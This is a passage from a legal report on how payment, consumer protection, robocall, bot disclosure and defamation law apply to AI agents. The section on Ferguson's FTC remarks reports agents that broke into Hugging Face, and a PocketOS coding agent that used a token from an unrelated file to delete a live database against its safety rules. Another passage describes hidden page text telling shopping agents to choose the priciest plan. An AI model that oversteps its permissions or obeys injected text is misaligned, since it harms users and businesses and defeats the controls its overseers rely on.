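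Technical controls could prevent some of these disputes. Stripe and OpenAI use a payment token that works only for one merchant and one total. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, according to FBT Gibbons, rejects spending beyond the consumer's limits before the payment goes through. That should stop the $900 purchase on a $600 limit, but it would not catch the wrong laptop at a price within the limit. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, which launched in November 2026, has the user approve each payment with a biometric check such as Face ID. This gives users a chance to notice a mistake, but anyone who approves a payment will find it much harder to claim later that it was unauthorised.

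### Agents that hold cryptocurrency wallets

Some agents pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Under x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, a website requests payment and the agent signs a transfer, which settles immediately. FBT Gibbons notes that nobody has a right under the protocol to reverse the payment. The student would have to persuade the fake shop to return her $900. Many stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, but they usually do so only when a court or law enforcement agency asks.

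It is unclear how far Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed an interpretation that would have applied the regulation to some stablecoins, but it withdrew the proposal that May.

Rules against money laundering are written as if a human or a firm is behind each account. Before a US bank opens an account for an individual, it must collect a name, a date of birth, an address and an identification number. An AI agent cannot supply these, so the student would open the account and let the assistant spend from it. An agent can skip that step with cryptocurrency, because software can generate the secret key that controls a wallet by itself, without any firm checking who is behind it. The first identity check may come only when somebody tries to exchange the coins for dollars at a regulated business.

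Money transmission rules apply to a business that accepts money, or something that substitutes for it, from one person and sends it to another. Such a business must register with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury, and usually needs state licences too. The rules probably cover a company that holds many customers' coins and sends them wherever the customers' agents direct, but not an assistant that pays for its user's own laptop.

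The hardest case is an agent that moves strangers' money with no company obviously in charge. FinCEN's 2019 guidance on virtual currency covers decentralised applications, which are programs that run on a blockchain without a central operator. If such a program transmits money, the guidance treats the program, its owners or operators, or both as money transmitters. But regulators cannot hold a program responsible for failing to register or report suspicious payments, so they would have to find the person who deployed the agent or controls its keys.

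Payment companies are trying to make that person easier to find. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are working with the payments firm Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol. The protocol would not identify the owner of a wallet that never uses their networks.

### Strong customer authentication in the EU

EU law puts more weight on checking the payer when a payment starts. Under the second Payment Services Directive, banks must generally require strong customer authentication for electronic payments. The payer must give at least two of three kinds of proof: something only they know, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone; and a physical characteristic, such as a fingerprint. For online payments, the approval must also be specific to an amount and a payee. If an agent were buying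 a laptop for a student in Paris, she would see €900 and the name of the shop before she approved the payment. She could notice that the agent had exceeded her spending limit or chosen an unfamiliar seller, though perhaps not that it had picked the wrong model.

FBT Gibbons explains how 3-D Secure, the card industry's system for authenticating online payments, blocks a purchase by an agent working alone. The bank's software detects that the order comes from a data centre and that nobody is typing or touching a screen. It flags the order as possible fraud and requires a one-time code or a fingerprint, which the agent cannot provide, so the payment fails. Merchants can charge a stored card later if the customer has already authenticated an agreement with them, such as a subscription, but an agent often chooses a shop where its user has no such agreement because they have never dealt with it.

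Visa (2026) announced in July that agents had begun making live purchases from European merchants. TinyFish reports that more than 30 card issuers took part and that the purchases relied on Visa's Payment Passkeys, which meet the EU requirements. A passkey can prove that the student approved an instruction, but it is less clear whether her approval on Monday covers an amount and a shop that the agent chooses on Thursday. Her approval more clearly covers the payment if she sets both in advance, but that leaves the agent much less to decide.

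The directive also divides losses differently from US law. If the bank did not require strong authentication, the payer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless she acted fraudulently. The payer can also claim a refund of an authorised card payment within eight weeks if she did not approve an exact amount and the charge was more than she could reasonably have expected. That could help a European student whose agent overspent, and Regulation E has no equivalent. Under UK law, too, whether a payment is authorised depends on the payer's consent, and the Treasury has consulted on whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need to change for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October 2026, and according to Chargeflow, the Treasury had not published a response by mid-November.

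## How does consumer protection law apply to agents that sell and agents that buy?

Consumer protection law holds a business responsible for what its AI agent tells customers, much as it does for an advertisement or a web page. It protects buyers less well when they use their own agents, because many of its rules depend on informing a human, who may never see the seller's page.

### What the FTC has to prove

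Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive" practices, and each word has its own test. The FTC set out its deception test in a 1983 policy statement that courts generally follow. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, and if the misleading point is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. Suppose the ink shop's sales agent wrongly tells customers that a cartridge fits their printer. The false claim matters to anyone buying ink, so the shop has deceived its customers even if nobody there knew what the agent was telling them, because the FTC does not have to prove that the shop meant to mislead anyone.

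Congress wrote the test for unfairness into the Act in 1994. An unfair practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. The test concerns effects, so it does not require intent either. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use it against Wyndham, a hotel group whose weak computer security had allegedly let hackers steal guests' card details, even though Wyndham had not wanted the theft. The FTC could make a similar argument against a shop that connects a sales agent to its customer records without adequate controls, if the agent then sends those records to strangers.

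The remedies are weaker than one might expect from the tests. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of section 5, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its quickest way to get refunds for consumers. Private parties cannot sue under the Act, so a customer with the wrong cartridge would have to sue under a state consumer protection statute or under contract or tort law.

### What Air Canada's chatbot told a customer

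A customer used tort law in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the British Columbia case in which the airline suggested that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Its answer linked to the airline's real policy, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt booked, flew to Toronto and back, and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

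Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following the link. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, said a customer has no reason to know that one part of the airline's website is accurate and another is not. It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, roughly the difference between the fare he paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

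The decision does not bind other courts, even in British Columbia, and it rests on negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a defence to that claim. That defence would be weaker under section 5, where the main question would be whether the answer was likely to mislead a reasonable traveller. The link would probably not help the company under section 5 either, because the FTC has long held that accurate fine print does not cure a false headline.

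### The robot lawyer and the review writer

Two FTC cases announced on the same day in September 2024 help distinguish a seller's own claims from customers' misuse of its product. The first was against DoNotPay, which sold a subscription chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC (2025), the company had not tested whether the chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired or retained lawyers to check its legal features. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*. It agreed to pay $193,000, to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, and to stop advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. The commissioners approved the final order 5–0 in January 2025. Whether the chatbot needed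 a licence to give legal help was a separate question.

The second case was against Rytr, which sold a package of more than 40 AI writing tools, including one that generated consumer reviews from a short prompt. The FTC alleged that these reviews contained specific details the user had never supplied, and that some subscribers had produced tens of thousands of reviews. It argued that Rytr had given its subscribers the "means and instrumentalities" to deceive others and that offering the tool was unfair, but it did not allege that Rytr itself had lied to anyone. Rytr settled, and Mondaq reports that the order banned it from providing any AI service that generates reviews or testimonials.

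Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chairman, opposed the settlement in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024). He and fellow commissioner Melissa Holyoak thought the complaint would expose the makers of almost any useful product to liability. Nelson Mullins' *Rytr or Wrong* quotes their examples, which include pencils, printers and smartphones. Ferguson argued that the seller of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses is liable only if they know, or have reason to know, that the buyer will use it to break the law. Holyoak added in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2024) that the FTC should not use settlements to advance claims that a court would probably reject. In *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), SIIA, a trade association for software companies, took up her argument that the harm was speculative.

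The dissenters later prevailed when the FTC, chaired by Ferguson, voted 2–0 on 22 December 2025 to set the order aside. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the FTC concluded that the alleged facts did not violate section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation without benefiting consumers. Alston & Bird reports that Rytr agreed to the withdrawal. No court ruled on the FTC's original theory, so a future Commission could revive it.

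Ferguson had supported the DoNotPay case, and the two positions are consistent because DoNotPay made its own promises about its product, while any false reviews would have come from Rytr's customers. By the same reasoning, the ink shop is liable if its sales agent makes false claims about cartridges. The developer that supplied the agent would generally not be liable unless it made false claims itself or had reason to know that the shop planned to deceive people.

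The comparison with pencils is weaker for AI agents than it was for Rytr. A Rytr subscriber had to copy each review and post it somewhere. An agent could open the accounts, write the reviews and post them from the developer's servers, and the developer might have a log of every step. The developer would then often have reason to know what its customer is doing, so it could be liable even under Ferguson's test. A separate FTC rule, in force since October 2024, bans businesses from creating or selling fake reviews.

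### Ferguson's objection to "rogue" agents

By September 2026 the FTC had turned its attention to agents that cause harm their developers say was unintended. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September, FTC Chairman Ferguson objected to describing such agents as independent actors. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes him promising to resist "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chairman. He argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody wonders what to do about the tool. He added that where companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had been following instructions.

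Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026), published five days after the speech, summarises his view that developers who instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that lead to hacks should be liable for the harm. It also reports that the FTC is investigating the industry and plans to demand information and testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

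Ferguson's remarks are not law. As Brinsa notes, no rule, statute or court decision backs them. A chairman's speech does not bind the Commission, and the FTC would still have to prove every element of deception or unfairness. That could be difficult in a case like the attack on Hugging Face, because the immediate victim was a company and section 5's unfairness test requires substantial injury to consumers. The FTC has sometimes treated small businesses as consumers, but it would have an easier case if the attack had exposed ordinary users' data.

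Brinsa's claim about audit trails also doesn't fit every incident. He describes a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses and had given the agent explicit safety rules. In April 2026 the agent ran into a credential problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume that held the live customer database. The deletion took about nine seconds. The agent broke its instructions but stayed within the access the token gave it. Calling the agent a tool rules out blaming the software, but doesn't settle whether PocketOS, the maker of the coding agent, the model's developer or the cloud provider should have prevented the deletion.

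Zweifel-Keegan concludes in *A view from DC* that businesses now need logs showing who authorised an agent's task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. He calls this a de facto federal standard. That is too strong for something based on a speech, but the advice is sensible because a company without such logs would struggle to rebut the FTC's account of what happened. He also notes that the FTC could enforce the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI developers made at the White House that week. A company that publicly promises safeguards and does not provide them may have deceived its customers, which can lead to a section 5 case even if the promise itself has no legal force.

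### The proposed statement on "suppression of accuracy"

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed to apply the deception test to the aims built into an AI system. An executive order of December 2025 had told it to explain when state laws that require changes to AI outputs conflict with section 5. Moriarty (2026) notes in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the order gave the FTC 90 days, so the proposal came late.

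The FTC (2026) argues that consumers reasonably assume an AI system is meant to give them a true answer, because AI companies advertise their systems as accurate and useful. In the FTC's view, a company that distorts its system's outputs to serve an undisclosed ideological aim could therefore be deceiving them. According to Inside Privacy (2026), the proposal also covers other hidden objectives, and a company could avoid liability by disclosing them prominently, though disclosure in its terms of service would not be enough. The proposal treats "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, as generally less of a concern. It also suggests that section 5 may override some state AI laws, such as Colorado's.

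The advocacy groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They argue that it violates the First Amendment. A language model has no neutral state that its developer could leave alone, because turning a raw model into a usable product means choosing which answers to reward. The groups regard those choices as protected expression. They compare the proposal to the FTC telling newspapers that readers expect the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological slant must change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. They also argue that the proposal exceeds the FTC's authority, and that its vague wording would let officials informally pressure AI companies.

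The newspaper comparison is persuasive for political answers, particularly since the proposal gives "so-called 'equity'" as an example of an improper objective, but much less so for a shopping agent. If a developer tells users that its assistant finds the best price but secretly programs it to favour shops that pay a commission, users have a false belief about the software's objective, and it costs them money. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* lists profit among the motives for steering that the proposal covers. The three groups accept that the FTC has authority over AI companies' marketing claims and billing.

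The FTC could probably bring that case without a new policy. It warned search engines in 2002 and 2013 that failing to distinguish paid results from ordinary ones could be deceptive. The problem is more serious with a shopping agent because the user may see only the purchase it made, not the list of results.

A business whose sales agent invents a discount should not benefit from the proposal's more lenient treatment of hallucinations. The proposal concerns what an AI company leads users to believe about its system's objectives. A shop that lets software quote its prices is making claims about its own goods, and a false price misleads the customer regardless of what caused the error.

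The statement was still a proposal when the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. Even a final version would only set out how the FTC interprets section 5, and courts would not have to agree.

### Who has been informed when software reads the page?

The student from the earlier laptop example now asks her assistant for a free photo editor. It finds an editor with a two-week free trial, enters her card details and accepts the terms. The checkout page shows in large type that the trial becomes a $15 monthly subscription. She notices the charges three months later.

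The main federal statute on automatic subscriptions is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. It bars an online seller from charging a consumer through such a subscription unless the seller clearly discloses the material terms before obtaining her billing information, gets her "express informed consent" before charging her, and gives her a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC adopted a broader "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024, but a federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025 before its main provisions took effect.

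The photo company met the first requirement, since the notice was clear and came before the card number. Consent is harder to establish. The company can argue that the assistant's click counts as the student's own act, as it generally would in contract law. It can also borrow the agency law rule that a principal is usually taken to know the important facts an agent learns while doing the job. On this reasoning, the student knew about the $15 because her assistant had processed the notice.

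That rule makes sense for human agents because they have a duty to pass on what they learn, and a principal can choose someone reliable. An assistant has no such duty, and its user may not know what it leaves out. The statute requires "informed" consent from the consumer herself in addition to a valid contract. If she asked for something free, it is hard to see how she gave informed consent to a monthly charge.

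A strict reading would still be hard on an honest seller like the photo company, which wrote a clear notice and may have been unable to tell that software was reading it. A fairer rule would depend on what the seller knew. The FTC already judges a practice aimed at a particular group by how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. A shop that invites AI agents to buy through a special data connection is dealing with people who will not see its web page. The FTC could reasonably expect the shop to send the renewal price in a form the agent can show its user, and to ask for the user's approval before the first charge.

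Some sellers may write one message for people and another for software. Suppose the photo company's page contains invisible text instructing AI agents to choose the most expensive plan. The student has not been misled in the usual sense, because she read nothing. A 2012 case suggests how the FTC might deal with this. Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges over tracking cookies in Apple's Safari browser. It had used hidden code to get around the browser's default block on such cookies, but the FTC based its charge on a false assurance that Google had given Safari's users. The invisible text includes no statement to a human, so the unfairness test would fit it better. The student loses money, she cannot reasonably avoid a trick she cannot see, and the text has no benefit to weigh against the harm.

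The assistant's developer could be liable as well. If it advertised that the assistant "reads the fine print for you" without testing that claim, its position would resemble DoNotPay's. If it made no such promise, section 5 offers the student little help, because US consumer law places no general duty of loyalty on software that shops for someone. Senator Warner's bill, the AI AGENT Act, aims to add one. According to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026), an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards would have to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", which roughly means putting the user's interests first.

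EU law gives consumers a remedy that depends less on what they read. Under the Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, and UK law gives a similar right. A student in Paris whose assistant chose the wrong laptop could send it back, even if she never saw the product page.

In *Sofatutor* (2023), a case about an online learning service, the EU's Court of Justice held that a consumer who starts a free trial normally has only one right to withdraw, which runs from the start of the trial. She gets a second 14 days when the paid period begins if the seller did not clearly tell her, when she signed up, that she would have to pay after the trial. If the seller told only her assistant, a court would have to decide whether that was enough. The directive also requires sellers to label an online order button with words such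 as "order with obligation to pay", and a consumer is not bound if the seller leaves them out. The label is meant to make a person pause before buying, but an assistant that has already decided to buy will press the button anyway.

### Ticket bots and the BOTS Act

Congress has regulated one kind of automated buying directly. The Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 covers tickets for public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It forbids circumventing a security measure that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of sales, such as a queue. It also forbids selling tickets obtained this way if the seller took part in the circumvention or knew, or should have known, about it. The FTC and state attorneys general enforce the Act, but ticket buyers cannot sue under it. The FTC can seek civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

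The FTC brought no cases under the Act until January 2021, when it settled with three New York ticket brokers. The settlements imposed judgments of about $31 million, but the brokers paid only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. In March 2025 President Trump ordered the FTC to enforce the Act rigorously, and two larger cases followed.

In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland ticket broker, alleging that it used disguised internet addresses and thousands of Ticketmaster accounts, many of them fictitious, to get around purchase limits. The complaint alleges that the company bought nearly 380,000 tickets in about 14 months for $57 million. It allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert that had a limit of six per buyer. The following month the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent, Live Nation, alleging among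 other things that Ticketmaster knowingly let brokers exceed the limits and then profited from the resales.

The Act's main prohibition applies equally to software and to a person who evades a limit by hand. It does not mention software, so despite the Act's name, using a bot is not in itself a violation. Suppose a fan asks her assistant to buy four concert tickets when the limit is six. If it signs in to her own account, waits in the online queue and pays, it has not circumvented anything. The result may be different if the site uses a puzzle to keep out automated buyers and the assistant solves it. Although the fan is still within the limit, the puzzle may be there to protect the queue, and solving it looks like circumvention. The Act does not expressly require intent for this violation, though civil penalties require actual knowledge or circumstances from which a court can fairly infer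 it. A fan who never heard about the puzzle would be an unlikely target, much less likely than a developer that designed its assistant to solve such puzzles and advertised that it could.

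## Which rules apply when an agent calls, texts or posts?

In the United States, a business generally needs people's consent before its AI agent phones them, and it can owe $500 or more for each call made without consent. The rules on texts are looser. A business whose agent posts online often has no duty to reveal that software wrote the post, but it may be liable if the post is false and damages someone's reputation.

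### Why an AI agent's voice is "artificial"

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice" but does not define the term. In 1991 the typical machine played the same recorded sales pitch to every household, whereas an AI agent can answer questions and change its pitch during the call.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which administers the Act, ruled unanimously that the restriction covers AI-generated voices. The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) describes such a voice as artificial "because a person is not speaking", whether the voice is invented or cloned from a real person. The FCC also refused to exempt technology claimed to be as good as a live human agent. It relied on its earlier ruling that soundboard calls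 need consent, even though a human operator listens to the call and clicks on each recorded reply.

The rule applies to calls to mobile phones and home lines, with some exemptions. The caller needs "prior express consent", which the FCC's rules require in writing if the call advertises or sells something. Suppose a customer gave the ink shop her mobile number for updates about a delivery. The shop's AI agent may phone her to say that the box is late, but it needs her written consent to phone with an offer of cheap paper. The agent must say at the start which business is responsible for the call, and a sales call must include a way to opt out. The ruling does not require the agent to say that it is an AI.

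The Act covers only outgoing calls, so a customer who phones the shop and reaches its AI agent has no claim under this rule. The rule can also apply to a consumer's own assistant. It covers an assistant that phones a plumber's mobile, but not one that phones a restaurant's landline to book a table. By advertising the number, the plumber has probably consented to calls about work.

### Ten thousand calls about ink

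Suppose the ink shop tells its sales agent to win back former customers, and the agent calls 10,000 of them on their mobiles without consent. Each customer can sue for $500 per call, or for her actual loss if that is greater. At one call each, the shop owes $5 million. If it broke the law wilfully or knowingly, a court may triple the award to $1,500 per call, or $15 million.

Customers don't have to prove that a call cost them money, and their claims are similar enough to suit a class action. In 2019 a jury found that ViSalus, a company that sold weight-loss products, had made 1,850,440 unlawful calls with a prerecorded voice. At $500 per call, the total came to about $925 million. An appeals court later told the trial judge to consider whether such a large total was unconstitutional. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports a proposed class action in Texas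 that makes a similar type of claim over AI voices. It accuses a Michigan-based law firm and two affiliates of using AI-generated calls to find clients.

The shop owes the basic $500 regardless of intent, even if nobody there expected the agent to use the telephone. Whether that amount can be tripled depends on what the shop knew. Courts disagree on whether a caller must know that the calls are illegal or only that it is making them, but a shop that never knew about the calls has a good defence against tripling on either view.

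The Act applies to whoever makes the call. To decide who that is, the FCC looks at who took the steps needed to place the call and whether anyone else was so involved that they should count as a caller too. A firm that only supplies dialling software usually doesn't count as a caller. The developer of an AI agent is more likely to count as one if its system picks the numbers, writes the script and dials from the developer's own servers.

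### What has changed since 2024

In August 2024 the FCC proposed that callers disclose their use of AI when they ask for consent and again on each call. The proposal does not appear to have become a rule.

A newer order took effect on 25 November 2026. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* that callers, who used to have to accept an opt-out made by any reasonable method, can now name one method, such as a website, if they disclose it clearly. The change is odd when callers are starting to use software that understands speech. If the ink shop had clearly told a customer to opt out on its website, she might still tell its agent to stop phoning her about deliveries. The shop could ignore her request, even though the agent could easily record it.

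The FCC has also considered relaxing the consent rule for political calls. In August 2026 Club for Growth, a conservative advocacy group, asked it to let political callers use prerecorded or AI voices in calls to mobile phones without prior consent, subject to call limits and opt-outs. The request was still pending on 20 October, according to *Political AI robocalls without consent* (The Dispute Index, 2026). The group told the FCC that the change would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate, according to *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (Swenson, 2026). Opponents point to the 2024 New Hampshire primary, when thousands of voters received a call in which a cloned voice of President Biden suggested that they stay at home. *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms* (Rouzer, 2026) warns of more such deepfakes.

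Laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still apply if the FCC granted the request, but they require proof of what the caller said and often of the caller's reasons for saying it. Under the consent rule, a voter only has to show that the voice was artificial and that she had not agreed to the call. Removing that rule would make deceptive calls harder to punish.

### Why an agent's texts may escape

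A federal appeals court held in *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023) that "voice" in the TCPA means something audible, so an ordinary text cannot contain an artificial voice. Squire Patton Boggs' *FCC Rules Voice Cloned Robocalls Are Covered by the TCPA* (2024) notes that the FCC's AI ruling does not require consent for using AI to write text.

The Act also restricts calling and texting with an "automatic telephone dialing system", or autodialler. It defines this as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator" and then dial them. Noah Duguid sued Facebook because it kept texting him alerts about logins to an account he did not have. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Facebook, holding that an autodialler must be able to use such a generator either to store the numbers or to produce them. Facebook's system was not an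 autodialler because it sent alerts to numbers linked to particular accounts.

An AI agent that texts 10,000 customers on the ink shop's list is probably not an autodialler either. It may choose each recipient and write a different message for each, but neither task involves a random or sequential number generator. The shop could owe $5 million for phoning these customers and nothing under the same part of the Act for texting them. The FCC's 2024 proposal, as quoted in National Law Review's *FCC Proposes First-of-Their-Kind TCPA Rules for AI-Generated Robocalls and Robotexts*, would not have closed this gap, because it would have covered AI-written texts only if the sender used an autodialler.

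The national do-not-call list gives consumers some protection against marketing texts, which the FCC treats as calls for this purpose. A person on the list can sue a business over more than one unlawful "telephone call" within 12 months, but whether that right covers texts now depends partly on where the person lives.

### Courts can disagree with the FCC

Courts used to treat the FCC's interpretations of the TCPA as close to binding in private lawsuits. The Supreme Court ended that in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), a dispute over unwanted faxed advertisements. The FCC had said the TCPA did not cover faxes received through an online service, and the lower courts had followed it. The Court held, 6–3, that a trial court must interpret the TCPA for itself and should respectfully consider the FCC's view but need not adopt it.

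In July 2026 a federal appeals court used that freedom in *Steidinger v. Blackstone Medical Services*. Customers had sued over texts and calls advertising home sleep tests, and the court held that a text is not a "telephone call" for private do-not-call claims. WilmerHale's *Seventh Circuit Rules that Text Messages are not Telephone Calls* (2026) notes that the decision binds courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin and covers only that provision. Eichhorn and Desilme (2026) stress that state laws on marketing texts still apply. Businesses elsewhere are already making the same argument, including the property listings company Zillow, in a case described in Law360's *Zillow Seeks Dismissal Of Fresh TCPA Class Action Over Texts*.

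A court could depart from the 2024 ruling on AI voices too, but that seems unlikely because the ruling follows the ordinary meaning of "artificial". The court in *Trim* also said in passing that an artificial voice includes a humanlike sound produced by artificial intelligence. Defendants have a slightly better argument about home lines, where the Act bans using an artificial voice "to deliver a message". They could claim that a conversation is more than delivering a message. The provision on mobile phones does not contain those words.

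The written-consent requirement is more vulnerable. Congress required "prior express consent", and the FCC added that consent to sales calls must be in writing. A court that reads the Act for itself could decide that spoken consent is enough. An AI agent could then ask for consent during one call and rely on it for the next.

### Is an AI agent on the line a party or an eavesdropper?

Federal law and most states allow someone to record a call if one party consents. About a dozen states require everyone's consent. In California, a person whose confidential call was recorded without consent can claim $5,000 per violation. An AI agent usually has to process the caller's speech, and many keep a recording or transcript. A business in California therefore needs to give clear notice at the start of the call, even though it is a party to the call.

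The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be a party to the call. The shop is a party, but the developer whose servers process the call may be an outsider listening in. Federal judges in California have used two tests to decide this. Some treat the developer as an extension of the shop, like a tape recorder, unless it uses the calls for its own purposes. Others treat it as an outsider if it is merely capable of using them that way. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a woman phoned a Domino's restaurant and reached an AI ordering assistant. The judge applied the second test and let her claim against the assistant's developer proceed because she alleged that the developer could use calls to improve its own products. Under that test, almost any AI developer might be an eavesdropper unless its contract prevents it from reusing the calls.

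### When must an agent admit that it is a bot?

California's bot disclosure law, in force since July 2019, prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The law applies only if the purpose is to deceive the person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot avoids liability.

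Suppose the ink shop gives its agent an account in the name of a retired teacher, who tells other users how much she saves on cartridges. The law probably covers this, because the shop invented the teacher to sell ink. It would not cover an agent that poses as a human to argue about films, and it might not cover a sales agent with a human first name if everything the agent wrote about the ink was true.

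The law defines a bot as an online account whose posts are all, or substantially all, "not the result of a person". An owner who writes a third of the posts could argue that the account is not a bot. The law's ban covers any public-facing website or app, not only the large platforms, which it defines as those with at least ten million monthly US users. It places no duty on platform companies, although they can ban automated accounts in their own terms.

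Newer state laws depend less on intent. A 2025 Maine statute bars businesses from using an AI chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless they tell the consumer otherwise. Utah requires many businesses to tell customers they are dealing with AI if the customer clearly asks. California has concentrated on companion chatbots, which, unlike an ink shop's sales agent, are used for friendship or emotional support. *CALIFORNIA OPENS THE COURTHOUSE DOOR* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes a law signed in September 2026, meant to protect children who use these chatbots, that allows lawsuits against operators for actual damages and legal fees.

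### Google's AI summaries in Munich

In January 2026, people who searched Google for a Munich publisher's name and the German word for "scam" saw an AI-written summary above the results. It stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices, described subscription traps and gave advice on refusing to pay. The AI had confused the publisher and a related company with other businesses, and none of the linked pages made the connection.

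The publishers complained to Google by email and through its online form, then sued. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court banned Google from repeating most of the claims (LG München I, 2026). Google could be fined up to €250,000 for each breach.

German courts had treated search engines as indirectly responsible for the pages they link to, so search engines had to act only after being notified of an obvious violation. The Munich court held Google directly responsible because the summary was Google's own statement. The AI had weighed several sources and written something that none of them contained, using algorithms that only Google could influence. Because the statement was its own, Google also could not use the EU's protection for companies that host other people's content.

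Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the summary to a newspaper headline, which can be unlawful even if the article corrects it. According to the translation in The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), the judges observed that the feature would lose much of its value if people generally regarded it as unreliable. They also worried that a lenient rule for Google could leave the publishers with no effective remedy, because the publishers could not sue the linked websites, which had never made the false claims.

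The decision is less strict than many headlines suggested. The court accepted that a duty to check might arise only after a complaint, but it did not have to decide the point because the publishers had complained. The ruling was also interim, and Google was preparing to appeal, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026).

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, sees German courts converging on this approach, citing decisions in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. However, Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI summaries, reasoning that users understand them as digests of other websites. The Munich and Berlin judges disagreed about how people read these summaries, although their results can be reconciled,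 since a summary might be Google's statement without being its advertising. The Hamm court has allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which may resolve part of the disagreement.

### Defamation and section 230 in the United States

The publishers would have had a harder case in the United States. Someone suing for defamation there must generally prove that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement of fact to somebody else, and was at fault. For a private person, fault usually means at least negligence. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted its truth.

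In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court applied these rules to ChatGPT. A journalist had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it falsely stated that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI on several grounds. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had displayed warnings about errors and the journalist had quickly worked out that the answer was wrong. It also found that releasing a system that OpenAI knew could make mistakes was not in itself negligent.

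The Munich court gave much less weight to a reader's ability to check. The facts explain part of the difference, since Google's summary contained no warning in its text and any member of the public might have read it. But the Georgia court's view of negligence would protect Google too, at least until someone complained.

In *AI and Liability* (June 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that a company should be liable for its AI's summaries as it would be for summaries by human writers. That would still leave many victims in the US without a remedy, because a publisher there is not liable for every honest mistake its writers make. The principle would help victims more in Canada, where a claimant need not prove negligence. The fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google in Ontario because an AI summary falsely called him a sex offender.

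A US claimant must also deal with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which prevents courts from treating an online service or its user as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". That protects Google when an ordinary search result links to someone else's lie. But the definition of a content provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. An AI company that generates a new sentence seems to fit that definition.

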